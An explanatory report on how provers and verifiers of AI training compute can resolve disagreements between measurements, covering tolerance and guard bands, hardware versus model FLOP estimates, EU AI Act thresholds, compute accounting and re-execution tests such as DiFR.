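# Resolving disagreements between independent measurements in AI compute verification

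## What a disagreement between measurements is

AI compute verification means checking claims about how much computation an AI developer has used and what it was for. The *prover* is the party being checked, such as the owner of a data center or that owner's government. The *verifier* checks the prover's claims, and may be a rival state, an international agency or a customer. Both will often have measurements of the same activity, and these will almost never match exactly. Somebody then has to decide whether the gap matters and what to do about it. The options include accepting small gaps, recalibrating the instruments, measuring again, calling in a third party, replacing the doubtful figure with a preset one, and handing the dispute to a political body. No AI agreement in force appears to set out a procedure for this, so most of the practical experience comes from nuclear, chemical and environmental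 monitoring.

Two governments that do not trust each other might both prefer that neither trains AI systems above a certain size, yet each might refuse to hold back without a way to check on the other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would gain from cooperating but neither dares to. Under some agreements, it adds, each state is both prover and verifier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, and they make verification a key part of it because of the lack of trust between states. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) judges that the verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research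 and testing.

### What a verifier can measure

Inspectors can count chips and install cameras to check that none leave the building. They can also meter electricity, or limit and monitor the data that flows between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how such checks could be combined into "compute accounting". The data center's operator keeps a register of what the chips did, and the verifier confirms entries in it, for instance by rerunning some of the declared work and comparing the outputs. The operator then argues that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

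Errors in the accounts can change whether a verifier can rule out a breach of a compute limit. Running 100,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 30 days gives 72 million chip-hours. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the A100 a peak of 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit number formats. If a verifier has confirmed 95% of the chip-hours, the unexplained 5% could hold about 4 × 10^24 FLOP at that rate (a FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, the usual unit for amounts of AI computation). That is below a hypothetical limit of 10^25 FLOP. But if measurement error has hidden a true unexplained share of 15%, that share could hold 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the limit.

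No single source of evidence is good enough to verify AI compute on its own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent verification methods: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each has different weaknesses. Chip features give the closest view of the computation, but the verifier may not trust the chip's supplier. Power meters can be added to existing hardware, but small deployments could fall within their margin of error. Interviews need no new technology, but their reliability depends on how well people lie. Combining several methods covers the gaps in each, but two of them may then contradict each other.

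### Four causes of a difference

*Random error* varies from one measurement to the next and shrinks when the verifier averages many measurements. If the readings are independent, the spread of their average falls with the square root of the number of readings, so averaging a hundred readings cuts it tenfold. Electrical noise in a power meter is mostly random error. Kimpson and colleagues reason that such noise averages away if monitoring lasts long enough, and they leave it out of their analysis.

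*Systematic error*, or bias, pushes a whole set of measurements the same way, so averaging does not remove it. If a meter reads 3% high, the average of a year's readings will also be 3% high. In compute verification, converting the meter's reading into a number of operations may introduce more error than the meter itself. Kimpson and colleagues write the power draw as P = rF + P₀, where F is the rate of operations, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is everything else, such as cooling and idle draw. To calculate F, the verifier must assume a value for r, but r changes with the number format, the values the chip multiplies and its voltage, all of which the prover controls. A verifier whose assumed r is 10% too low will consistently overestimate the computation by 11%, even with a perfect meter. On A100 chips, a verifier with only the power record could not, in the worst case, rule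 out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. With the most restrictive extra conditions, which include re-running declared work, the figure fell to 0.059.

Sometimes both instruments are sound but measure *different quantities*. A power meter responds to every operation the hardware executes, while a developer may have declared only the operations the training algorithm requires. The declared number is smaller whenever the hardware does extra work, even though neither figure is false. A similar problem arises when the verifier wants to know what kind of work is running. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that looks for the rhythm of training, a cycle of high and low power about once a second. They point out that it detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself, so other loads with a similar rhythm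 also set it off.

The last cause is *falsification or tampering*. The prover may make a false declaration, or tamper with an instrument or with the recordings that the verifier compares its readings against. A verifier that is a rival state also has a motive to exaggerate, so the prover will not stay satisfied with a procedure that guards only against the prover.

An experiment in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) suggests that an honest mistake can produce a large disagreement between measurements and that cheating can produce none. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of a single AI chip, recorded the chip doing its declared work, and fitted a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the current departs from the recordings. When the recordings lacked idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip spent idling as declared.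 Kimpson notes that such an omission can happen without cheating, for example if the operator declares three kinds of activity and the inspectors record only one. When Kimpson instead corrupted the recordings with training, the monitor could miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work.

### Three questions to keep apart

People disputing measurements tend to conflate three questions: whether the readings agree, given how precise they are, whether the true value exceeds the limit, and whether anyone is at fault.

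Whether two measurements disagree, whether the prover exceeded a limit, and whether the prover is at fault are separate questions. Readings of 0.5 and 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, each accurate to within 5%, differ by far more than their errors can explain, but both are well below a limit of 10^25 FLOP. Something is wrong with the measurements or with a declaration, but neither reading indicates a breach. Two readings can also agree closely and both exceed the limit, in which case the measurements are consistent but the prover appears to have breached the limit. Fault is a separate question because an honest prover may exceed a limit by miscounting, and a dishonest one may stay below it. Statistics can help a good deal with the first question and somewhat with the second, but the third needs evidence about who knew and did what. Baker and colleagues therefore list ambiguous findings and the attribution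 of a violation as separate problems.

### Testing whether two readings agree

The test starts from the *standard uncertainty* of each reading, the expected spread of its error expressed as a standard deviation. If errors follow the usual bell curve, about 68% of readings fall within one standard uncertainty of the true value, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. Two readings x₁ and x₂, with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, are compatible if

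|x₁ − x₂| ≤ k√(u₁² + u₂²).

The square root is the standard uncertainty of the difference, and k is a multiplier that the parties choose beforehand. The right-hand side is the *tolerance band*, the range within which they accept a difference without further inquiry. The test comes from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) definition of *metrological compatibility of measurement results*. According to IUPAC, if a result fails the test against the others, either a measurement was wrong, perhaps because somebody understated its uncertainty, or the quantity changed between measurements.

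Suppose the prover reports 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run and the verifier estimates 1.10 × 10^25, each with a standard uncertainty of 5%. In units of 10^25 FLOP, the uncertainties are 0.0475 and 0.055, which combine, as the square root of the sum of their squares, to 0.073. The readings differ by 0.15, or about 2.1 combined standard deviations. The same two readings therefore agree under a tolerance band of 0.22 (k = 3) and narrowly disagree under one of 0.145 (k = 2).

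The choice of k does change the balance between false alarms and missed violations. The *false alarm rate* is the share of honest cases that a test flags, and the *detection probability* is the chance that it flags a violation of a given size. With only random error, k = 2 flags about 4.6% of honest pairs and k = 3 flags about 0.27%. If the prover's figure is too low by 0.22 × 10^25, which is three combined standard deviations, k = 2 catches the violation 84% of the time and k = 3 catches it half the time. Lowering k from 3 to 2 therefore improves detection but produces about seventeen times as many false alarms. Violations much smaller than the band mostly pass with either value, which is why Baker and colleagues warn that methods built on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise.

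A false alarm rate also means little without knowing how often the test runs. On simulated data center power, with no attempt to disguise the training, the detector built by Kimpson and colleagues caught at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false alarm rate. Each test covered five minutes, which makes 288 tests a day, so an honest data center would set off about three alarms a day if the tests were independent. To monitor for a full day, Kimpson and colleagues use a much stricter false alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole monitoring run.

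The formula assumes that the two errors are independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail. If both parties calibrated against the same faulty standard, they share part of their error, and that part cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap in the example is 2.9 combined standard deviations instead of 2.1, so it is harder to attribute to measurement error. A more serious problem is that two instruments with a shared bias can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

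### Guard bands and the burden of doubt

In the worked example, the readings agree under the three-sigma rule (k = 3) although the limit of 10^25 lies between them. The prover can claim compliance and the verifier can claim a violation, but the compatibility test supports neither claim. Averaging the two readings gives 1.025 × 10^25. If the errors are random and independent, the chance that the run exceeded the limit is about three in four, which is too high to ignore but too low to establish a violation.

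*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), covers decisions where a measurement determines whether something meets a requirement. Its simplest rule takes the reading at face value. Very close to the limit, that rule can be wrong up to 50% of the time in either direction. The guide also calls it "shared risk", since both sides bear the errors. The other rules insert a *guard band*, a margin between the legal limit and the reading at which a decision changes.

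If the band is below the limit, the verifier accepts compliance only when the reading is below the band. A band two standard uncertainties wide keeps the chance of accepting a violator to at most 2.3%. If the band is above the limit, the verifier declares a breach only when the reading is above the band. OIML illustrates this with speeding tickets. For a radar with a 2% standard uncertainty and a limit of 100 km/h, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding need a reading of at least 100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h, where 3.09 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 99.9%. With a 5% standard uncertainty and a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP.

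| Rule | Threshold (10^25 FLOP) | Reading of 0.95 | Reading of 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard band | 1.00 | Compliance | Breach |
| Guard band below the limit | 0.87 | No proof of compliance | No proof of compliance |
| Guard band above the limit | 1.18 | No proof of breach | No proof of breach |

The guard band turns two contradictory verdicts into one, and who benefits depends on which side of the limit the band is on. If it is below the limit, the uncertainty counts against the prover, which must show that it complied. A prover that wants a 95% chance of passing then has to plan for about 0.80 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth below its allowance. If the band is above the limit, the uncertainty counts against the verifier, and a run of 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP passes half the time. Better instruments shrink the disputed zone for both parties (at 1% uncertainty the thresholds move to 0.97 and 1.03),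 provided that bias has already been removed, as the guide assumes. They do not determine which side the band should be on. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of error. Between states, that choice is a matter for negotiation, preferably before any reading is taken.

The required confidence can also depend on the consequences of the decision. Another example in the guide is nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter in food animals. Some animals produce it naturally, so the threshold is 2.00 µg/L. A laboratory treats a sample as suspect from 2.37 µg/L, the point at which it is 95% sure that the threshold has been exceeded. A suspect sample only goes on to a confirmation procedure, so 95% is enough. In the training example, 95% confidence requires a reading of about 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier's reading of 1.10 × 10^25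 would then justify a second measurement, though it is well below the 1.18 × 10^25 needed to find a breach.

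## Counting training compute in two ways

The same training run can yield estimates of 0.95 × 10^25 and 1.10 × 10^25 FLOP even if no instrument is faulty and no declaration is false. The two standard ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model, use almost entirely different information.

The hardware-based estimate is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the *utilization*, the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieved. Inspectors can count chips, a meter shows when they are active, and manufacturers publish peak speeds. Utilization is the hard part. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research center, give a typical range of 20–60% for language models,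 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

The model-based estimate, for a *dense* model (one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text), is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. The formula omits most of the cost of relating the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this hardly matters: Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. *Mixture-of-experts* models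 use only some of their parameters on each token, so P has to be the number of active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but activates 100 billion at a time, using the wrong P gives a tenfold overestimate.

### One run, two totals

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 180 billion parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens. The model-based estimate is 6 × 1.8 × 10^11 × 8.8 × 10^12, or 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP. Training takes 30 days on 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit formats. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.56 × 10^25 operations in that time. A verifier who assumes 43% utilization gets 1.10 × 10^25. Assuming 20% would give 0.51 × 10^25, and assuming 60% would give 1.54 × 10^25. The two methods agree only if utilization was 37%.

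Chips typically run about twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones, so a verifier who uses the peak speed for the wrong format can be off by a factor of two before making any assumption about utilization.

The developer could offer its own measured utilization to reconcile the two totals, but this may add no information. Developers usually report *model FLOP utilization* (MFU), which they calculate by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations the model needs per token, then dividing by the peak speed. If the verifier puts that number into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out and the formula reduces to the model-based estimate. The two totals then agree perfectly because they are the same calculation, and both contain any error in the count of operations per token.

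*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) describes such an error in a training job on 288 chips at NVIDIA. The job reported an MFU of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the company's fleet, but counters on the chips showed 25.58%. The training software had used a formula that did not fit the model's unusual architecture.

When developers publish enough detail to make both estimates, the two are usually fairly close. Erben and colleagues report that the estimates for 23 models differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they cite earlier work that found gaps of up to a factor of two. They suggest that regulators ask for both estimates and treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They propose using the harmonic mean as the official figure, which is 2ab/(a + b) for estimates a and b. For the invented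 run, the harmonic mean is 1.02 × 10^25.

These two suggestions work badly together, because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower number. A provider that reported 3 × 10^25 from its hardware and 0.35 × 10^25 from its model would stay within the factor of ten, and the harmonic mean would be 0.63 × 10^25, compared with an ordinary average of 1.7 × 10^25. A regulator could still catch this by asking for the inputs to each formula, as Erben and colleagues also recommend, but they acknowledge that comparing estimates does not detect fraud if the provider has falsified the inputs consistently. Billing records from a cloud company would give a more independent count of chip-hours, though they are less useful if the cloud company and the developer are closely linked.

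### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

Two totals for the same training run can differ because one counts only the operations that the training algorithm requires (*model FLOP*) and the other counts every operation the chips execute (*hardware FLOP*). A better estimate of utilization will not close this gap. For example, a developer might declare 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips execute 1.33 × 10^25 because they repeat some operations.

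Developers usually repeat operations to save memory. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the original six, which makes hardware FLOP a third higher than model FLOP, as in this example.

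Developers can also recompute only the activations that take up a lot of memory but need little computation. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives the ratio of hardware to model FLOP as about 1 + s/6h, where s is the length of the training texts in tokens and h is the width of the model's layers. With s = 8,000 and h = 16,000, the extra work is about 8%, although the operation counts given alongside the formula seem to imply s/18h, or about 3%. Chips also do unnecessary work when they pad matrices to fit fixed block sizes. Pedersen and colleagues measured this overhead at an average of 2–3% for large, well-aligned matrices, with a maximum of about 9%.

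A wider tolerance band would be a poor way to settle such a difference. It would have to accept a gap of a third, so a prover that did no recomputation could add 0.33 × 10^25 FLOP of secret training to a declared 10^25 and still pass. Both figures in the example are true, so the parties need to define the quantity they are limiting. They could also require the prover to declare both figures and its recomputation method, which the verifier could check by rerunning a sample of the work.

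### The European thresholds

The European Union had to choose such a definition because its AI Act attaches legal duties to training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10^23 FLOP as an indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, provided the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks and meet further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

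The count that providers report to the Commission covers computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including generating private synthetic training data, even if the developer later discards the data. Providers need not count evaluations, failed experiments, training separate reward models, or recomputing activations. A power meter registers all of this work, so an honest report should be lower than a measurement of everything the chips did. Verifiers cannot use the measurement to check the report unless the provider also lists what it left out.

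Providers may use any estimation method, and the guidelines describe both of the formulas above. In the provider's best judgement, the estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits.

The provider compares its estimate directly with 10^25, without adjusting for this 30% margin. An estimate of 0.99 × 10^25 therefore requires no notification, although the true value could be almost 1.29 × 10^25 within the permitted error. In the invented run, the estimates of 0.95 × 10^25 and 1.10 × 10^25 are within 30% of each other, but only the higher one triggers a notification. A provider that honestly considers both estimates accurate enough can choose the method that keeps it below the threshold.

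The hardware formula also leaves some doubt about whether recomputation counts. The guidelines define U as the average percentage of utilization, so a provider that reads it from chip counters will include recomputed operations, while one that uses MFU will exclude them. Both seem to be allowed, since the guidelines only say that recomputation *need not* count. The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilization. In one, an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100 chips comes to 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP. At any utilization below 46%, it would fall under the 10^23 threshold.

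*Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on a family of models for legal and other professional work, uses the hardware formula to calculate 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model, about 2.2 times the result of assuming 30% utilization throughout. The developer took the utilization of each training stage from measurements on a smaller model, and in one stage it was 56% with a spread of 19 percentage points. If every stage were off by its full spread in the same direction, the total would change by about 17%, within the Commission's margin.

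A regulator might worry more about the first stage, which accounts for over half of the total and has a stated utilization of 85%, far above the usual range for language models. If it were 50%, the total would be 22% lower. *Thomson* also names the model-based formula as a cross-check, but gives no figure from it. The total is so far below 10^25 that none of this affects the model's legal status, but the same uncertainties would matter for a run close to the threshold.

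A provider can contest its classification when it notifies the European Commission, but the argument is about the model's capabilities rather than the number of operations. The provider has to show, for instance with benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason for exemption. Before rejecting the argument, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The extra duties apply in the meantime.

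If a provider fails to notify the Commission about a model above the threshold, the Commission can itself designate the model and may fine the provider. The procedures for contesting a decision include no step for comparing the two sides' estimates, measuring again or calling in a third party. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, so a dispute over what counts as training compute could end up there. More providers may soon have to make these estimates. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

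### Accounting for everything the chips did

The European thresholds apply to one model at a time, but a verifier looking for secret training has to account for all the work in a data center. In Baker and colleagues' version of compute accounting, the verifier estimates total use from sensors outside the chips and subtracts the use accounted for in verified declarations. The main difficulty is that no outside sensor directly measures how fast a chip is computing, and utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this.

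| Option | Total use | Use explained by declarations | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: assume efficient work | Active chip-hours | Declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed MFU) | The assumed MFU |
| B: convert measurements into operations | Hardware FLOP estimated from power and other readings | Declared model FLOP × assumed ratio of hardware to model FLOP | Energy per operation; the assumed ratio |
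| C: match physical patterns | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose power or data traffic fits a verified workload | Workloads that imitate the pattern |

The chips in the invented run were active for 7.2 million chip-hours. If their MFU was 37%, the declared training explains all of them. But Baker and colleagues want the verifier to assume a high MFU, so that a prover cannot hide computation by running more efficiently than expected. A verifier who assumes 50% will accept only 5.3 million chip-hours as explained. The other 1.9 million could have been used for another 0.33 × 10^25 FLOP, so an honest developer with less efficient software comes under suspicion. If the verifier instead assumes 37% and the prover secretly achieves 50%, the declared training appears to explain all the chip-hours, and the prover can hide 0.33 × 10^25 FLOP.

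Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume an MFU that is achievable in practice and help the prover reach it. This would give technology to a rival, although they expect the gains to be limited because developers already commonly reach about 50% MFU in training.

Recomputation raises the same problem. If the developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips execute 1.27 × 10^25 operations for 0.95 × 10^25 model FLOP. A verifier who allows for no recomputation is left with 0.32 × 10^25 unexplained operations, though the developer has hidden nothing. If the verifier allows for full recomputation, a developer with enough memory can store its activations instead and use the 0.32 × 10^25 operations for something else. An agreement could cap the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP. Setting the cap at one would remove the ambiguity but make training considerably less efficient.

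The verifier also has to convert power into operations. In experiments on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that a prover could match the energy use of an honest run while hiding work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. Baker and colleagues show how a prover could exploit the conversion by misreporting which server does which job. Suppose that, for a given power reading, one server can do either 100 operations of job X or 200 of job Y, and a second server can do either 200 of X or 100 of Y. The prover claims to have run X on the first server and Y on the second, but does the reverse. It can then show results for both declared jobs and has 200 operations left over. The verifier can prevent this by accepting only explanations that assign jobs to servers efficiently.

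**Option C.** The verifier can run the declared workload on similar hardware in a secure facility to learn what pattern it should produce. This avoids the conversion into operations, but a prover may be able to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern. Baker and colleagues see some value in combining this option with Option A, since software changes that raise MFU may also alter the pattern.

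All these errors are roughly proportional to the total, so the amount of undeclared work they can hide grows with the size of the facility and the length of the period. The cluster in the example performs about 1.1 × 10^25 operations a month at 43% utilization. The table shows how much undeclared work different errors could hide, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Error in the total | One cluster, one month | One cluster, one year | Ten clusters, one year |
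|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.7 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 4.0 | 40 |

An error of 10% is harmless for one month at one cluster, but over a year it leaves room for a run above 10^25 FLOP. If the error were random and independent from month to month, it would shrink to about 3% over the year and leave room for only 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But a wrong assumption about MFU or energy per operation biases every month's estimate in the same direction, so the error stays at 10%. The Commission's 30% margin may be reasonable for estimating a single model's training compute, but it would be far too loose for an agreement that covered many large data centers.

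### Counters inside the chips

Data from the chips themselves can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Pedersen and colleagues estimate utilization from two counters on NVIDIA chips, one for clock speed and one for the share of clock cycles in which the matrix-multiplication circuits are active. They multiply that share by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed, which requires no knowledge of the model.

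In controlled tests on single matrix multiplications, this figure was within two percentage points of the correct one after a correction for padding. At 40% utilization, two points would be a 5% error in the total. The fit was looser across 608 real training jobs, where the correlation between the counters and the MFU reported by the software was 0.78, so differences in one account for only about 61% of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreement came from two faulty formulas in the software, which the comparison exposed. Some is also expected because the counters include recomputed operations, which MFU excludes.

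*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) tests a model that predicts a chip's power draw from its utilization (MFU). It compares the predictions with measured power for training limited mainly by arithmetic speed rather than memory. An earlier model of this kind had not been checked against hardware measurements. With a reliable conversion from MFU to power, a verifier could predict a declared run's electricity use and compare it with the meter reading.

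Chip counters are therefore good at catching honest mistakes, such as the faulty formula in the 288-chip job, but a prover that wants to cheat could falsify the readings because it controls the hardware and software that report them. Kimpson and colleagues note that trustworthy readings would require both tamper-resistant connections to the counters and monitoring software that the verifier can confirm has not been altered, neither of which exists yet.

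## Re-running a declared AI workload

A verifier that does not trust the prover's chip counters can check a declared computation by running it again, which is called *re-execution*. The prover supplies the model, input and output, and the verifier runs the input through the model on hardware it trusts and compares the result with the declared output. With most software, the two would match exactly if the declaration were honest. But two runs of an AI model on the same input often give slightly different numbers, and sometimes different text, so a mismatch alone does not show that the prover lied.

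### Why honest runs differ

AI chips mostly use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the chips round as they add. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

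Different chips also add numbers differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a sum of four products whose correct value is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020, but an NVIDIA L40S returns 0 because the small terms are lost when added to much larger ones.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation between runs to the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software decides how to split up a sum partly by the size of the batch, so the answer to one request can depend on how busy the server is. Random timing inside the chip is a less likely cause, because one chip multiplying the same matrices a thousand times usually gives the same result.

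Thinking Machines sent a large open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the randomness in its word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A rounding difference had changed which of two nearly tied tokens ranked first, and because each token depends on the earlier ones, the answers diverged from there.

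Differences in software version or chip can also change the results of a re-run. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software changed a model's internal values by 1–5%. The A100 and H100 chips gave different values for the same prompt, while the H100 and H200, which share a design, gave identical ones.

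### Measuring the difference: DiFR

One response is to accept that honest runs differ and measure by how much. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, do this for *inference*, the use of a trained model to produce outputs. (The name stands for "divergence from reference".)

1. **Share the random seed.** A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. If both parties use the same seed, they add the same noise, so their choices can differ only because of rounding or because the prover did something else.

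2. **Score each token.** The verifier feeds the prompt and the prover's entire answer through its own copy of the model. It always continues from the prover's tokens, so one early difference does not throw off the rest. For each token, it subtracts the total of the prover's choice from the highest total. The result is zero if both chose the same token. If the verifier's favorite has 10.02 and the prover's token has 10.00, the score is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. The verifier caps extreme scores and averages over many tokens.

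3. **Calibrate on honest hardware.** The verifier runs the declared model on trusted machines, in every setup that the parties accept as honest, and records the scores.

4. **Set a threshold.** The verifier picks a score that honest runs rarely exceed, for instance one that gives a false alarm rate of 1%, and flags anything above it.

The second step takes less computing time than producing the original answer, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of normal generation.

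The tests covered three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The prover and verifier typically chose the same token over 98% of the time, although the rate ranged from about 95% to 99.9% depending on the setup. One violation tested was 4-bit *quantization*, which stores the model's parameters with less precision to save memory and computation. A quantized model still chose the expected token about 92–93% of the time, so a handful of tokens gives little evidence of whether the prover used one.

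With 300 tokens, the test distinguished the quantized model from honest runs with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest sample scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But AUC also includes thresholds that would produce many false alarms. When limited to false alarm rates below 1%, the AUC for the 30-billion-parameter model was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

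The prover can also send a *fingerprint* of the model's activations, which compresses thousands of internal values into a few numbers. A quantized model produces different values even when it chooses the same tokens, so two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. Fingerprints confirm that the declared model processed the text, but not that it chose the tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried the token test on five companies that served the same open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to the public. Two scored close to what they advertised and three diverged more. Two of those three were using an older conversation template, which wraps different instructions around the prompt, and this probably explained much of the gap. The test had found a real difference, but one that may have had nothing to do with cutting corners.

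*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a similar test that compares an output with an idealized run at full precision. The reasoning is that honest rounding errors follow a predictable distribution, while swapping the model or quantizing it heavily produces larger errors. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) also proposes a similar test, with a tolerance calibrated for models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching. For one way of compressing those lists, the smallest tested tolerance that accepted every honest result was ten times wider for one model than for another, but it was the same on a desktop with an NVIDIA chip and on an Apple computer. A tolerance may therefore carry over between machines better than between models, though two machines are weak evidence.

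### Pooling honest results from different chips

The third step of DiFR is the most open to dispute, because someone has to decide which setups count as honest. That choice hardly mattered for the two smaller models, but it mattered a great deal for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The table shows that model's results when the verifier used H200 chips and vLLM, a common program for running language models.

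| Prover's setup | Honest? | Average score | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chip and software as the verifier | Yes | 0.00 | 99.9% |
| A100 chip | Yes | 0.02 | 97% |
| HuggingFace software instead of vLLM | Yes | 0.06 | 95% |
| Working memory stored in 8 bits | No | 0.02 | 96% |
| Parameters stored in 4 bits | No | 0.05 | 93% |

An honest run on an A100 had the same average score as a run with compressed working memory, and honest HuggingFace runs scored worse than the 4-bit model. If the verifier pools all honest setups to calibrate its threshold, the tolerance band has to be wide enough for the noisiest of them, and small deviations on the quieter setups disappear inside it. (The 4-bit model remained easy to detect. The averages omit tokens that the verifier's settings rule out entirely, and the 4-bit model chose those almost five times as often as the HuggingFace setup did.)

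The smallest deviation that Karvonen and colleagues tested was a slight increase in *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen. When the prover and verifier had matching setups, the test could detect it from a few thousand tokens. With a pool of honest A100 and H200 runs, the test did no better than chance at a 1% false alarm rate, even with 10,000 tokens. Adding the HuggingFace runs to the pool also made the compressed working memory hard to detect.

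Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of their main pool because they judged a difference that large to be more than noise. They say the user has to decide what is acceptable. In an agreement between states, the prover would want every setup it might use in the pool, and each noisy setup accepted would widen the tolerance band for all the others. Calibrating a separate band for each declared setup would avoid this, but the verifier would then have to know which setup produced each output.

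### Removing the tolerance

If the verifier knows that much, it may not need a tolerance at all. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran unmodified inference software on a range of NVIDIA chips and compared repeated runs. The results were identical to the last bit as long as five things stayed the same:

- the chip model;
- the model's parameters, in the number format actually used;
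- the parallel layout, meaning how the operator divides the model among chips;
- the versions of all software, including any custom code;
- the batch size at each forward pass.

Different physical chips of the same type gave the same results. Changing the content of the other requests in a batch did not affect the results either, as long as the number of requests stayed the same.

The first four items rarely change while a server is running. The fifth changes constantly, but recording it takes only one whole number per forward pass. At 50 passes a second, a server would log about 4.3 million numbers a day, or 17 megabytes at four bytes each. Servers that mix new prompts with half-finished answers in the same pass also have to log the type and length of each request. Instead of storing the model's internal values, the prover can keep a *hash*, a short cryptographic fingerprint, of one set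 of values from late in the computation, since almost any earlier change would alter the hash.

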